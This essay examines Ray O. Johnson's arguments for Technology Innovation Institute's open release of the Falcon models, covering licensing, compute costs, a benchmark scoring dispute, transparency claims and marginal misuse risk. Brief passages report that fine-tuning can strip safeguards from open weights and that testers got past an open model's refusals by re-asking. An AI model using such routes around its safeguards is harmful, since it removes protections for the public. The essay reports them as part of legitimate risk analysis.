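# Ray O. Johnson's public case for releasing the Falcon language models openly

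## Who Johnson is, and what it means to release a language model openly

Ray O. Johnson is an American engineer and executive who ran the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, from August 2021 to May 2024. During that time TII built Falcon, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. In 2023 TII put the Falcon models on the internet for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Google did not release their best models this way. Johnson argued for that choice in public, but only briefly, in short press release quotations, one signed article and a few interviews. Many of the arguments now associated with Falcon come from unsigned TII text or from other people, chiefly Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council that oversees TII,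 and the TII researchers Ebtesam Almazrouei and Hakim Hacid.

Johnson came to language models late in his career, after working in defence. *Ray Johnson*, a biography from Bessemer Venture Partners, the American venture capital firm he joined in 2015, lists Air Force assignments in laser systems, electro-optics and command and control, a doctorate in electrical engineering, and nine years as chief technology officer of the arms and aerospace company Lockheed Martin, where he led more than 70,000 people. His move to Abu Dhabi had little to do with AI. TII's August 2021 press release, *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints Eminent Technologist Dr Ray O. Johnson as CEO*, listed seven research centres in fields such as cryptography, quantum technology and directed energy, none of them for AI. In it, Johnson spoke of "breakthrough solutions that transition to the market". TII then had about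 375 researchers, scientists and engineers. It had over 1,100 scientists and researchers by 21 May 2024, when *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints New CEO* announced that the cryptography and robotics researcher Najwa Aaraj was succeeding him. Johnson has since returned to Bessemer, according to a later biography from the aircraft company Boom Supersonic.

### Who owns TII and who pays for it

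TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), a body of the Abu Dhabi government. The emirate's ruler created ATRC by a law of 20 May 2020, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020). The law attaches ATRC to the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, which approves its budget and strategic plans and receives a report from it every three months. ATRC's money comes from annual government appropriations, returns on its investments, and grants and outside support. A secretary general, Al Bannai, runs it from day to day under a board whose first chairman was Sheikh Khalid bin Mohamed bin Zayed, a member of the ruling family. As TII's chief executive, Johnson therefore had several layers of government above him, and he probably did not decide alone to give away the institute's best-known product.

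ATRC's *Our Structure* describes the three organisations through which ATRC works. ASPIRE funds and manages research programmes, TII does the applied research, and VentureOne commercialises the results by licensing them or founding companies. ATRC launched VentureOne in 2022 to "monetize all IP being generated at TII's centers and beyond", according to its press release, *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces New Commercialization Arm*.

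That seems at odds with free downloads, because an owner who lets everyone use a model without paying gives up licence fees, the most obvious way to earn money from it. But an owner can also earn money in other ways. VentureOne later founded AI71, which sells products and services built on Falcon, as reported in Middle East AI News' *ATRC plans to launch three new tech ventures by year end*. So the open release need not have been charity, and nothing in ATRC's founding law calls for charity. The law does make ATRC responsible for carrying out strategies for the intellectual property that its research produces.

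### What weights are and what their holder can do

A language model consists of a design, which fixes the order of the calculations, and a very long list of numbers used in them, called weights or parameters. The weights are useless before training. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. TII trained the model it later called Falcon 40B, after its 40 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, the computer turns the question into numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

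Whoever has the weights and knows the design therefore has the model. Forty billion weights stored in a common two-byte format take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send text to the developer's computers and get text back. The developer can see each request, refuse it, charge for it, change the model at any time or cut the customer off. Releasing the weights removes most of this control. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the consequences in a 2024 report on open weights, and they bear on nearly every argument for and against releasing Falcon.

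Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on machines they choose, so a hospital or a bank doesn't have to send its records to the developer. This also means the developer can no longer watch for misuse. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, perhaps in a language that the original text hardly covered. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. People also use it to remove safeguards, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can lose that behavior when trained on different examples. Users can also pass the model on to others, with or without changes.

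The other benefit of releasing the weights is that outsiders can test a model for flaws more deeply than a question-and-answer service allows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

All of this requires a computer powerful enough to run the model. Just before Falcon appeared, Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that consumer hardware is unlikely to run large models, so people who are allowed to download one may not be able to use it. This was a real limit for a model of Falcon 40B's size in 2023, and an argument for openness based on access for everybody has to address it.

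### Why a release is final

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it cannot undo an open release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users from getting the model, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it and post it again. The developer also cannot fix a fault for everyone, since nobody has to install the new version.

Meta found this out in the weeks before Falcon's debut. It had offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, users of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package, and others soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests. NTIA noted that people tend to run large models in commercial data centres rather than at home, so takedowns may be more effective for those models. Still, a developer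 who wants to base a release decision on evidence has to gather it beforehand.

### Degrees of openness

Language model releases range from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and adds that a release's benefits and risks depend on which parts of the model the developer publishes. Four degrees of openness are enough to follow the argument over Falcon.

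| Degree of openness | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access to a closed model | Answers from the developer's computers, sometimes fine-tuning there; no weights | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Weights under a restricted licence | The weights, for the users and purposes that the developer approves | LLaMA (Meta, February 2023) |
| Weights under Apache 2.0 | The weights, for any purpose, including business, without royalties | Falcon 40B (TII, 2023) |
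| Weights with training data and code | The means to study how the model came about and, with enough computers, to train it again | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

*Falcon Ascends* reported that Falcon 40B was licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and grants patent rights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives GPT-NeoX, from the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, as its example of a fully open model.

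The ladder is a simplification because it doesn't separate which parts a developer publishes from what the licence lets people do with them. One example is BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built together. Solaiman counted it as fully open because its makers published all the parts, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it a step lower because its licence restricts use.

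In the strict sense, "open source" means a licence under which anyone may use, study, change and share the work. Most models called open source are better described as open-weight, because their developers hold back the training data and code, and it is debatable how far anyone can study a model without those. TII and the press both used "open source" loosely. In May 2023, Kelsey Warner of The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the emirate had released Falcon's "source code", and mentioned the weights, which were the important part of the release, further down as an addition.

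### The two camps in early 2023

By the time TII announced a model, large companies had been closing theirs for some years. Solaiman traced releases from 2018 to 2022 and dated the shift to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months while it studied the risks. After that, language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed fairly open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. OpenAI usually sold restricted access, and Google and its sister company DeepMind often gave none. The fully open models came mainly from groups founded to promote openness, such as EleutherAI.

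The companies' stated reason was misuse. Warner, in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, wrote that Google and OpenAI worried people could use such models to spread misinformation or other dangerous content. OpenAI also cited competition. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety in the technical report, which downes.ca quotes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its work so freely. If AI was going to become extremely powerful, he said in remarks that Boucher reproduces, "it just does not make sense to open-source". But in a talk at Stanford, in a clip from STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme, he said that competition was the main reason for keeping models closed at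 that point. Models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason, he said, but it would become so later.

If Sutskever, OpenAI's own chief scientist, did not think the models of the day were dangerous enough to withhold on safety grounds, then the misuse argument was weak against a Falcon model that TII compared with GPT-3. It could still be strong against later models. Sutskever also expected that within a few years everyone would see open release as unwise, but he was wrong even about his own company. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the firm had been "on the wrong side of history" on open release, although not all his colleagues agreed, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August.

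Meta took a position between the camps. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it argued that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding large models and from correcting their bias and falsehoods. But to "prevent misuse", Meta granted access case by case and licensed LLaMA only for noncommercial research, so a start-up could not lawfully build a product on it.

Advocates of openness thought that keeping models closed held back innovation and kept the benefits from spreading. Some also made a commercial argument. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted in May 2023 that the open platform would win. Solaiman gave more weight to power. Only a few rich organisations, most of them in Western countries, can build such systems, and if they also control all access, they decide how the systems behave for everyone else. One might have expected an institute in Abu Dhabi to make this argument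 immediately.

### The announcement of 15 March 2023

TII did not release Falcon openly at first. It presented the 40-billion-parameter model, then called "Falcon LLM", on 15 March 2023, in the same week as GPT-4. TII's *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023) claimed that the model outperformed GPT-3 and had needed only 75 percent as much computation to train. The second claim can be checked with a common rule of thumb, which estimates the number of operations in training as six times the parameters times the tokens. That gives 6 × 40 billion × 1 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²³, for Falcon. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, needed roughly 3.15 × 10²³, so the ratio is 76 percent. The performance claim had less support that week because, as Middle East AI News' *Can UAE-built Falcon rival global AI models?* pointed out, nobody outside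 TII had yet published a ranking.

TII wrote that Falcon "advances UAE's sovereign capabilities in AI with proprietary LLM". It recommended the model to companies and governments that wanted to run it on their own premises and keep confidential data there. Those customers would need the weights, but TII would not have to publish them. A vendor can install a closed model on a paying customer's machines under contract, as vendors have long done with other software, and a reader in March 2023 could reasonably have expected TII to do the same. Middle East AI News noted that TII had announced no commercial plans, and praised Falcon as intellectual property developed in the UAE. The Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, called it the country's "very own home-built rival to ChatGPT".

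In his brief contribution, Johnson called 2023 "the year of AI", described Falcon as a landmark and "just the beginning", and promised news of a large increase in capabilities by the end of the year. He said TII would "press on to give this region its own AI success stories", in line with the UAE's National AI Strategy. The two colleagues quoted with him, Almazrouei and the chief researcher Mérouane Debbah, talked about the country's economic plans and the uses of language models in health care, education and film, but none of the three mentioned open release.

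"Proprietary" may have meant only that TII had built the model itself instead of adapting someone else's, and TII did not rule out a release. But the reasons Johnson and TII gave in March were national, and would have applied equally to a closed model. They made the case for openness about ten weeks later, when TII released the weights.

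## The release of Falcon 40B in May 2023: access, start-ups and computing power

On 25 May 2023 TII announced that anyone could download Falcon 40B, several smaller models and part of the text it had trained them on. In the press release, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office published, TII called Falcon 40B "open source for research and commercial use" and promised "unprecedented access" to researchers and smaller businesses. It pointed out that most developers who shared language models allowed only noncommercial use, as Meta had with LLaMA.

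TII also invited researchers and entrepreneurs to propose uses for Falcon in fields such as health care, engineering and coding. The best projects would receive computing power for training, which TII described as an investment. VentureOne, ATRC's commercial arm, would provide more computing power to turn the most innovative ideas into products. So TII had a business interest in what people did with the free model, although it did not publish the terms of the investment.

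### A royalty that lasted five days

The conditions were stricter than the announcement suggested. TII added a licence file to the model's Hugging Face page on 26 May, according to the change log of TII's *falcon-40b* (2023). The TII Falcon LLM License (2023) allowed people to use, alter and share the model free of charge as long as it brought in no money. Anyone who expected revenue had to apply to TII in writing for permission, which TII did not commit to granting. If TII agreed, it would set a royalty, normally 10 percent, on any revenue above $1 million a year that came directly or indirectly from using Falcon. A company earning less than that would owe no royalty but still needed permission.

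The licence also treated any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative of Falcon, so the royalty could extend to a model that contained none of Falcon's weights. This was not an open source licence in the strict sense. TII more or less acknowledged this in the introductory note, warning readers that the terms differed from those of other "open source" licences.

On 31 May TII dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0. *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (TII, 2023) attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and quoted only Almazrouei, not Johnson. TII did not mention any complaints about the first licence, and it is unclear whether complaints prompted the change. The speed of the reversal suggests that the reception played a part, since an institute planning a royalty-free release would be unlikely to draft a royalty clause first. Another possible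 reason is that Falcon had just reached first place in a public ranking, which gave TII more to gain from wide use. The old licence text stayed online for a while, and when a developer asked in jdpressman's *Ambiguous License* which licence applied, TII answered that it was Apache 2.0.

### Johnson's statement

Johnson's part of the 25 May announcement was about computing power, which he called "the new fuel that drives technological innovation". He said that it speeds up both the training of AI systems and their practical use, and predicted that offering it to the winners of the call would be "game-changing" for innovators.

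Johnson did not mention the weights, the licence or openness. His remarks would have applied equally if TII had kept Falcon closed and given the winners computing time and private access to the model. The arguments from access, transparency and accountability appear in TII's unsigned text, and the phrase "disrupting LLM access" is Al Bannai's. Almazrouei came closest to Johnson's point when she told Warner that developers usually cannot afford computing resources on this scale.

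Johnson could have connected the release with computing power. A developer that gives away finished weights has already paid for the computation that produced them, so others don't have to. A start-up that used the weights saved that expense but still had to pay some costs of its own.

### The cost of using a free model

Training Falcon 40B took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, later gave the figure as 2,800 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the two figures agree.

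According to TII's model card, *Falcon-40B*, training took two months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, or about 553,000 chip-hours. Cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour per chip in 2023. At those rates, anyone who downloaded Falcon 40B avoided a training run that would have cost between $1.1 million and $2.2 million, not counting salaries, data preparation and failed experiments.

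Anyone running Falcon 40B still needed a machine with enough memory to hold its 80 gigabytes of weights, and more for the calculations. The smaller model was much easier to run. TII's *Falcon-7B* recommends at least 16 gigabytes of memory for it.

| Model | Weights at 2 bytes each | Memory TII recommended | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 14 GB | At least 16 GB | A good personal computer |
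| Falcon 40B | 80 GB | At least 85–100 GB | Two data-centre chips with 80 GB each |

At the same prices, renting two such chips around the clock for a year costs $35,000 to $70,000. That is enough to run one copy of the model, and a busy service would need several.

Most users also had to fine-tune the model, as TII advised on the model card. This takes little computation. Fine-tuning Falcon 40B on ten million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original training, or about six chip-hours on the chips that trained Falcon. Memory is the bigger problem. The standard method keeps about 16 bytes per parameter in memory, because it also has to store the adjustments to each weight. Falcon 40B therefore needs 640 gigabytes, or at least eight of the largest A100s. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra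 ones.

Even under the first licence, computing was a larger expense than the royalty for a small start-up. With revenue below $1 million, it owed TII nothing, but its computing bill could run to tens of thousands of dollars. Johnson was right to treat computing power as the scarce resource, and TII later called access to it "a significant barrier" in *The Falcon Ambassador's Program*, a scheme to fund researchers. Because computing power was scarce, the release also helped companies that had plenty of it to rent out. By early June Amazon was offering Falcon 40B to its cloud customers, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Falcon 40B Takes Flight* (2023), and Microsoft added the Falcon models to its own cloud catalogue. A start-up that used Falcon to avoid depending on OpenAI might well have ended up depending on Amazon, although it could at least take the model elsewhere.

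Because they had the weights, users could also reduce the hardware they needed, which customers of a closed model cannot do. In *tiiuae-falcon-40b*, a user called maddes8cht posted versions of Falcon 40B that store each weight less precisely. Some take up only 17 to 22 gigabytes, which is small enough for a single high-end gaming card, though they lose some accuracy.

### RefinedWeb

For researchers, the training text may have been as valuable as the models. TII and the French company LightOn built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, discarding nearly 90 percent of the documents as non-English, low-quality or duplicate. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found that small models trained on RefinedWeb alone did better than models trained on The Pile, a widely used collection that includes hand-picked sources such as books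 and scientific papers. Developers had generally believed that a good model also needed such sources, so the result was useful to groups without the staff to curate them or the money to license them.

TII released 600 billion of RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens. Nobody could rebuild Falcon 40B from these alone, since TII had trained it on a trillion tokens, including books, code and online conversations that it did not release. But 600 billion tokens is twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Researchers again needed computing power to make full use of the extract. Training a model with seven billion parameters on all of it would take about 58,000 chip-hours, or well over $100,000 at the prices above.

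### First place on the leaderboard

A free model also has to be good enough to be worth using. On 29 May, TII announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that Falcon 40B had taken first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, ahead of the largest LLaMA model. The leaderboard ranked downloadable models by their results on four tests. *Falcon Ascends*, published in The Batch, a newsletter from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, accepted the ranking. It praised Falcon for outperforming LLaMA at a lower training cost, and took the model's origin in Abu Dhabi as evidence that "AI talent is everywhere".

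Others were suspicious. Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?* pointed out that TII had not yet published a paper on the model. LLaMA's score on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was also far below the score Meta had reported. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the ranking, and another researcher, Yao Fu, ran MMLU himself and found LLaMA ahead.

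Hugging Face investigated with help from a member of the Falcon team and someone who had worked on evaluating LLaMA. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for scoring MMLU. The test's original program checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as the answer. Stanford University's HELM has the model write the letter. The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The order of the models depended on these details.

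| Model | Original program | HELM | Leaderboard's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon 40B beat both LLaMA models under the leaderboard's scoring program but lost to both under the other two. In Hugging Face's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, developers argued that Falcon's lead came from the scoring rather than the model. Hugging Face then switched to an updated program that matched the original one and reran all the models. If the four tests count equally, the switch adds 3.7 points to LLaMA 65B's average but only 0.8 to Falcon 40B's. TII has still continued to advertise that Falcon 40B ranked first for two months after its launch. The leaderboard used the old scores for more than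 half of that time, because Hugging Face was still rerunning the models in early July, as its staff explained in hilmi1's *Leaderbord NOT up to date*.

The correction weakens TII's publicity more than it weakens the case for access. Start-ups could not lawfully build products on LLaMA, so they had to compare Falcon with other models they were allowed to use. Of these, GPT-NeoX scored barely above the 0.25 that guessing would produce, while Falcon 40B scored more than twice that. Falcon 7B's score, in the bottom row, is a more serious problem for the access argument. People could run this model on their own computers, but it also did little better than guessing. It may still have been useful for simpler jobs, particularly after fine-tuning, but Falcon 40B, which scored much higher, needed data-centre hardware.

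Outsiders were able to settle the dispute because they had both models' weights. Two of the three programs need the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, and Hugging Face noted that companies with closed models do not always reveal these.

### Evidence of use

In June 2026, three years after the release, TII's Hugging Face page for Falcon 7B showed 371,627 downloads in the previous month. Ollama, which makes a program for running models on one's own machine, showed 139,100 downloads on its *falcon:40b* page by August 2025, apparently for all sizes of Falcon together. These figures are high for such old models, but they do not measure the number of users, since an automated system can download the same files repeatedly. They also do not show whether anyone built a business on Falcon. AI71 did, but it belongs to the same government group as TII and could have had the weights without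 a public release.

The call for proposals is the fairest test of Johnson's prediction and should have produced better evidence. On 7 June, TII's *Falcon 40B* (2023) reported an "overwhelming response" but gave no number. Applicants had to describe their method and expected results and estimate how much computing power they needed, and a unit of more than 40 AI scientists was to assess every proposal. The call had closed by 5 September. TII's web page about the model, *Falcon 40B*, said that five companies and individuals had made the shortlist and that the winners would receive computing power from VentureOne. The page still said this in January 2026, and TII does not appear to have named any winners. It may have helped some of them without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that the support Johnson called game-changing reached any start-up.

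Later contests had clearer results. Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, reported that AI71 offered up to $50,000 in computing power in a call of its own. AI71 also held a Falcon hackathon with thousands of participants, and Zawya reported that Sirocco Ventures, a UAE company, won the top prize. But AI71 ran both contests on its own hosted service, where developers send requests to Falcon without downloading it, so it could have run them with a closed model.

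## Johnson's 2023 article and interviews: transparency, responsibility and misuse

Johnson discussed the risks of AI in three short texts that were not TII press releases: a signed article in June 2023, a magazine interview that autumn, and a remark of a few sentences for the same magazine. He connected open release with responsible use only in the interview.

In *Innovating toward a responsible AI future*, a blog post for Israeli readers on the news site The Times of Israel, Johnson asked whether AI's potential harms outweigh its benefits. He answered that the dystopia of 1980s science fiction films "still seems far-fetched", because modern governments were approaching the technology responsibly. As evidence he pointed to Israel, which had published principles for responsible AI research in late 2022 and had decided to form working groups on a national policy. One country's example is thin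 support for a claim about governments in general, and Johnson called the working groups only "a good start".

The claim also fits poorly with his next remarks, in which he encouraged Israeli colleagues to learn about Falcon 40B and use it in their research. He cited its first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which it owed to a disputed scoring method. A government can pressure a company that runs a closed model, but it has much less control over people who run their own copies, possibly in another country. If responsible government keeps AI safe, open release makes the government's job harder, a problem Johnson did not discuss.

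The article's two sentences on transparency come from the press release in which TII dropped Falcon's royalty on 31 May, with one verb changed. One describes a "thriving ecosystem" of collaboration, and the other a move that "promotes transparency, inclusivity, and accelerated progress in AI". In the press release, "the move" was the end of the royalty, which let more companies use Falcon but revealed nothing more about the model, whose weights had been public for days. Executives often sign text that their press office has drafted, so the borrowing is weak evidence of what Johnson believed. But it means the article can't count as a separate argument for open release based on transparency.

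### The argument in the autumn interview

Johnson came closer to an argument in the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East interview *Science, Research and Deep Tech are Leading the Wave of Innovation*. He referred in it to Falcon 180B, which TII released in September 2023, and to the run-up to COP28, the UN climate conference that opened in Dubai at the end of November. He called ethics and responsible use "paramount" for Falcon and said that by open-sourcing the models, "we encourage transparency and accountability in AI development". He added that TII was inviting the global community to help refine the models, thereby ensuring that ethical considerations would shape their development and use.

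TII had named transparency and accountability as aims before Johnson took them up, since Fast Company Middle East listed both in its report on the May launch. Johnson added a rough idea of how openness would lead to responsible use. He didn't spell it out, but he seems to have meant that outsiders can inspect an open model, some will find faults, somebody will fix them, and the model will become safer.

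The chief executive of the writing software company Grammarly made a similar argument in the World Economic Forum's *Why open-source is crucial for responsible AI development*, naming Falcon as an example of an open model and writing that third parties can audit the data and code of such models.

### What outsiders can inspect

Having a model's weights helps outsiders examine it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), they can compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour, attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and study the patterns inside the network, which a question-and-answer service hides.

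But the weights alone do not show why a model behaves as it does. Nobody can find a bias or a factual error by reading forty billion weights the way programmers read source code. To find out where a fault came from, a researcher usually needs the training text as well.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, therefore argue that people should judge the openness of each component separately. They criticise the EU's AI Act for being lenient with developers who publish weights without demanding transparency about datasets in return, which they consider crucial to meaningful accountability. One of their examples is an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset for training image generators. The investigators could find the images because the dataset was public, and the generators' weights would hardly have revealed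 them.

Falcon's training data was partly open. Falcon 40B's model card broke the training text down by source, with 82 percent from RefinedWeb and the rest from books, online conversations, code and technical writing. TII published only an extract of RefinedWeb, so an outsider could look for the origin of a fault in some of the web pages but not in the books or the conversations. The claim Grammarly's chief executive made about auditing data was therefore only partly true of Falcon, his own example. The card also said "Paper coming soon" where readers would expect evaluation results, and the full technical paper appeared in November, about six months after the model.

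Johnson mentioned accountability together with transparency, and open weights do let outsiders hold a developer to its claims, as the leaderboard dispute showed. Johnson made one such claim in his interview when he called Falcon 180B "the world's most powerful AI model". TII's researchers, Almazrouei and colleagues, found that it scored below GPT-4 on all four tests they used to compare the two.

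Holding someone responsible for harm is harder with an open model. According to the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, open projects often have no single body in charge of security or ethical use, so responses to misuse can be slow and inconsistent. If someone altered Falcon and used it to cause damage, it would be unclear whether to blame that person, the company that hosted the altered copy or TII, and TII would probably never hear of most such cases.

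### Finding faults and fixing them

Johnson was right that openness attracts inspection. On 20 June 2023, less than four weeks after the release, Robust Intelligence (2023), a company that sold security testing for AI, published a risk assessment of Falcon-7B-Instruct, the small version tuned to follow instructions. The company found the model "fairly operationally robust" overall, including against prompts designed to draw out misinformation, and advised businesses to run their own tests for their intended use. But this was only one vendor testing the smaller model, and customers can also test a closed model with prompts if its owner allows it.

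Johnson's argument is weakest on fixing faults. Maintainers of open source software can add an outsider's correction to the next version, but there is no equally routine way to combine many people's changes to a model's weights. Johnson did not say how an improvement made in Tel Aviv would get back into Falcon. People who fine-tune a model mostly improve only their own copies.

TII could have published corrected weights, but it had no way to recall the old copies, so people could have kept using them. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into open weights, sometimes by accident during ordinary fine-tuning.

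Johnson's argument therefore holds for people who already want to use AI responsibly, because having the weights lets them test the model and adapt it to their needs. But he spoke of *ensuring* ethical use, which openness cannot do.

### The safety testing TII published

Testing a model before release matters more if the developer can't reliably fix it afterward. TII published many warnings but very few safety tests.

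On the Falcon 40B card, TII described the model as "raw" and warned that it would carry the stereotypes and biases common online. The card listed production use without an adequate assessment of risks, and any use that people might consider irresponsible or harmful, as out of scope, and it recommended guardrails. These were only recommendations, since the Apache 2.0 licence does not require a risk assessment. TII's *Falcon-180B* repeats the warnings almost unchanged. Even *Falcon-7B-Instruct*, which covers a version tuned for chat, advises users to develop their own guardrails.

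In the technical paper, Almazrouei and colleagues evaluated the models on 18 language tasks and one programming task, none of which measured whether the models would produce harmful or biased text. The only relevant check was on the training data. TII measured how much of it was toxic, meaning "rude or disrespectful", and found a level similar to The Pile's. The researchers acknowledged that this check left out social bias and harmfulness. They "strongly" recommended that users add guardrails and evaluate bias and harm themselves, and they left alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend, to later projects.

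A reasonable defence of this is that Falcon 40B was a base model for developers, and its risks depended a lot on what they built with it. A hospital's summarising tool and a chatbot for teenagers need different tests. But some questions don't depend on the product, such as whether the model gives usable instructions for a crime, and TII was in a better position to answer them than a start-up with three employees. Almazrouei and colleagues hoped that openness would bring "vibrant collaborative efforts to improve the safety and reliability" of language models. In practice this meant most testing would happen after the release, when TII could no longer withhold the model in response to the results.

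TII treated its largest model, Falcon 180B, differently. It released the model under its own licence with restrictions related to responsible use, but Johnson called both models open source. Such a licence gives TII legal grounds to object to any misuse it discovers.

### Misuse and marginal risk

In his remark for the NextTech series of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Johnson noted that Elon Musk and others had called for regulation of AI, but said that whatever the rules, "there are always opportunities for misuse of things". He was talking about new technologies in general and did not mention Falcon. Still, his point weakens the reassurance in his Times of Israel article, which relied on governments to keep AI safe.

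The concession that people will misuse AI under any rules can support either side of the debate over open release. A supporter can argue that people will also misuse closed models, so it may be better to equip many defenders than to rely on a few companies' precautions. An opponent can argue that if some misuse is certain, the developer should keep the ability to notice and stop it, and that releasing the weights gives up most of that ability. Who is right depends on how much harm a particular model makes possible that people could not have done without it.

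The marginal risk of releasing a new model is the risk society would face with the model added to existing tools, minus the risk it already faces from those tools. Johnson didn't argue from marginal risk in any of the three texts, but it is his best defence.

In May 2023, Falcon 40B was roughly comparable to GPT-3, a 2020 model. Almazrouei and colleagues found it better than GPT-3 and closest to Chinchilla, a 2022 model that DeepMind had not released. The scores they reported on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, show how far Falcon 40B was from the best models of 2023.

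| Model | MMLU score | Access in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 28.0 | Open weights |
| Falcon 40B | 57.0 | Open weights |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 68.9 | Open weights, from July |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | OpenAI's service |
| Falcon 180B | 70.6 | Open weights, from September |
| GPT-4 | 86.5 | OpenAI's service |

Falcon is better compared with weights that were already circulating than with OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI could monitor for misuse. The leaked LLaMA models had been available since March, and the largest of them beat Falcon 40B on MMLU under the test's original scoring. Criminals could also use much smaller models. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, whose makers built it on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with only six billion parameters.

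The licence strengthens this defence. Fraudsters would ignore LLaMA's ban on commercial use anyway, so Falcon's more permissive terms helped only people who obey licences, such as honest start-ups. Most of what Falcon 40B added to the existing supply of open models therefore went to these users. On this evidence the release probably did little harm, though TII published no measurements that would have shown this in advance.

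Marginal risk is a difficult standard because each release can raise the baseline for the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, even if each one looks acceptable on its own. If, for illustration, every release raised the existing risk by 5 percent, ten releases would raise it by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), yet every developer could say that its own model had changed little. TII released Falcon 180B less than four months after Falcon 40B, and the newer model took about 15 times as much computation to train.

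### Open weights in 2025 and 2026

Open models have since become far more capable, and the defence that worked for Falcon 40B does not automatically apply to them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated networks. One of these tests was a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

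GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because they came from a small set of networks, which also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI also cautioned that open models might not match the large jump that two closed models had made in April. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked a few more times.

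An open model may add risk even when equally capable or better closed models are already available, because the developer of a closed model can monitor users and ban them. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same capabilities without the safeguards, and that time is getting shorter.

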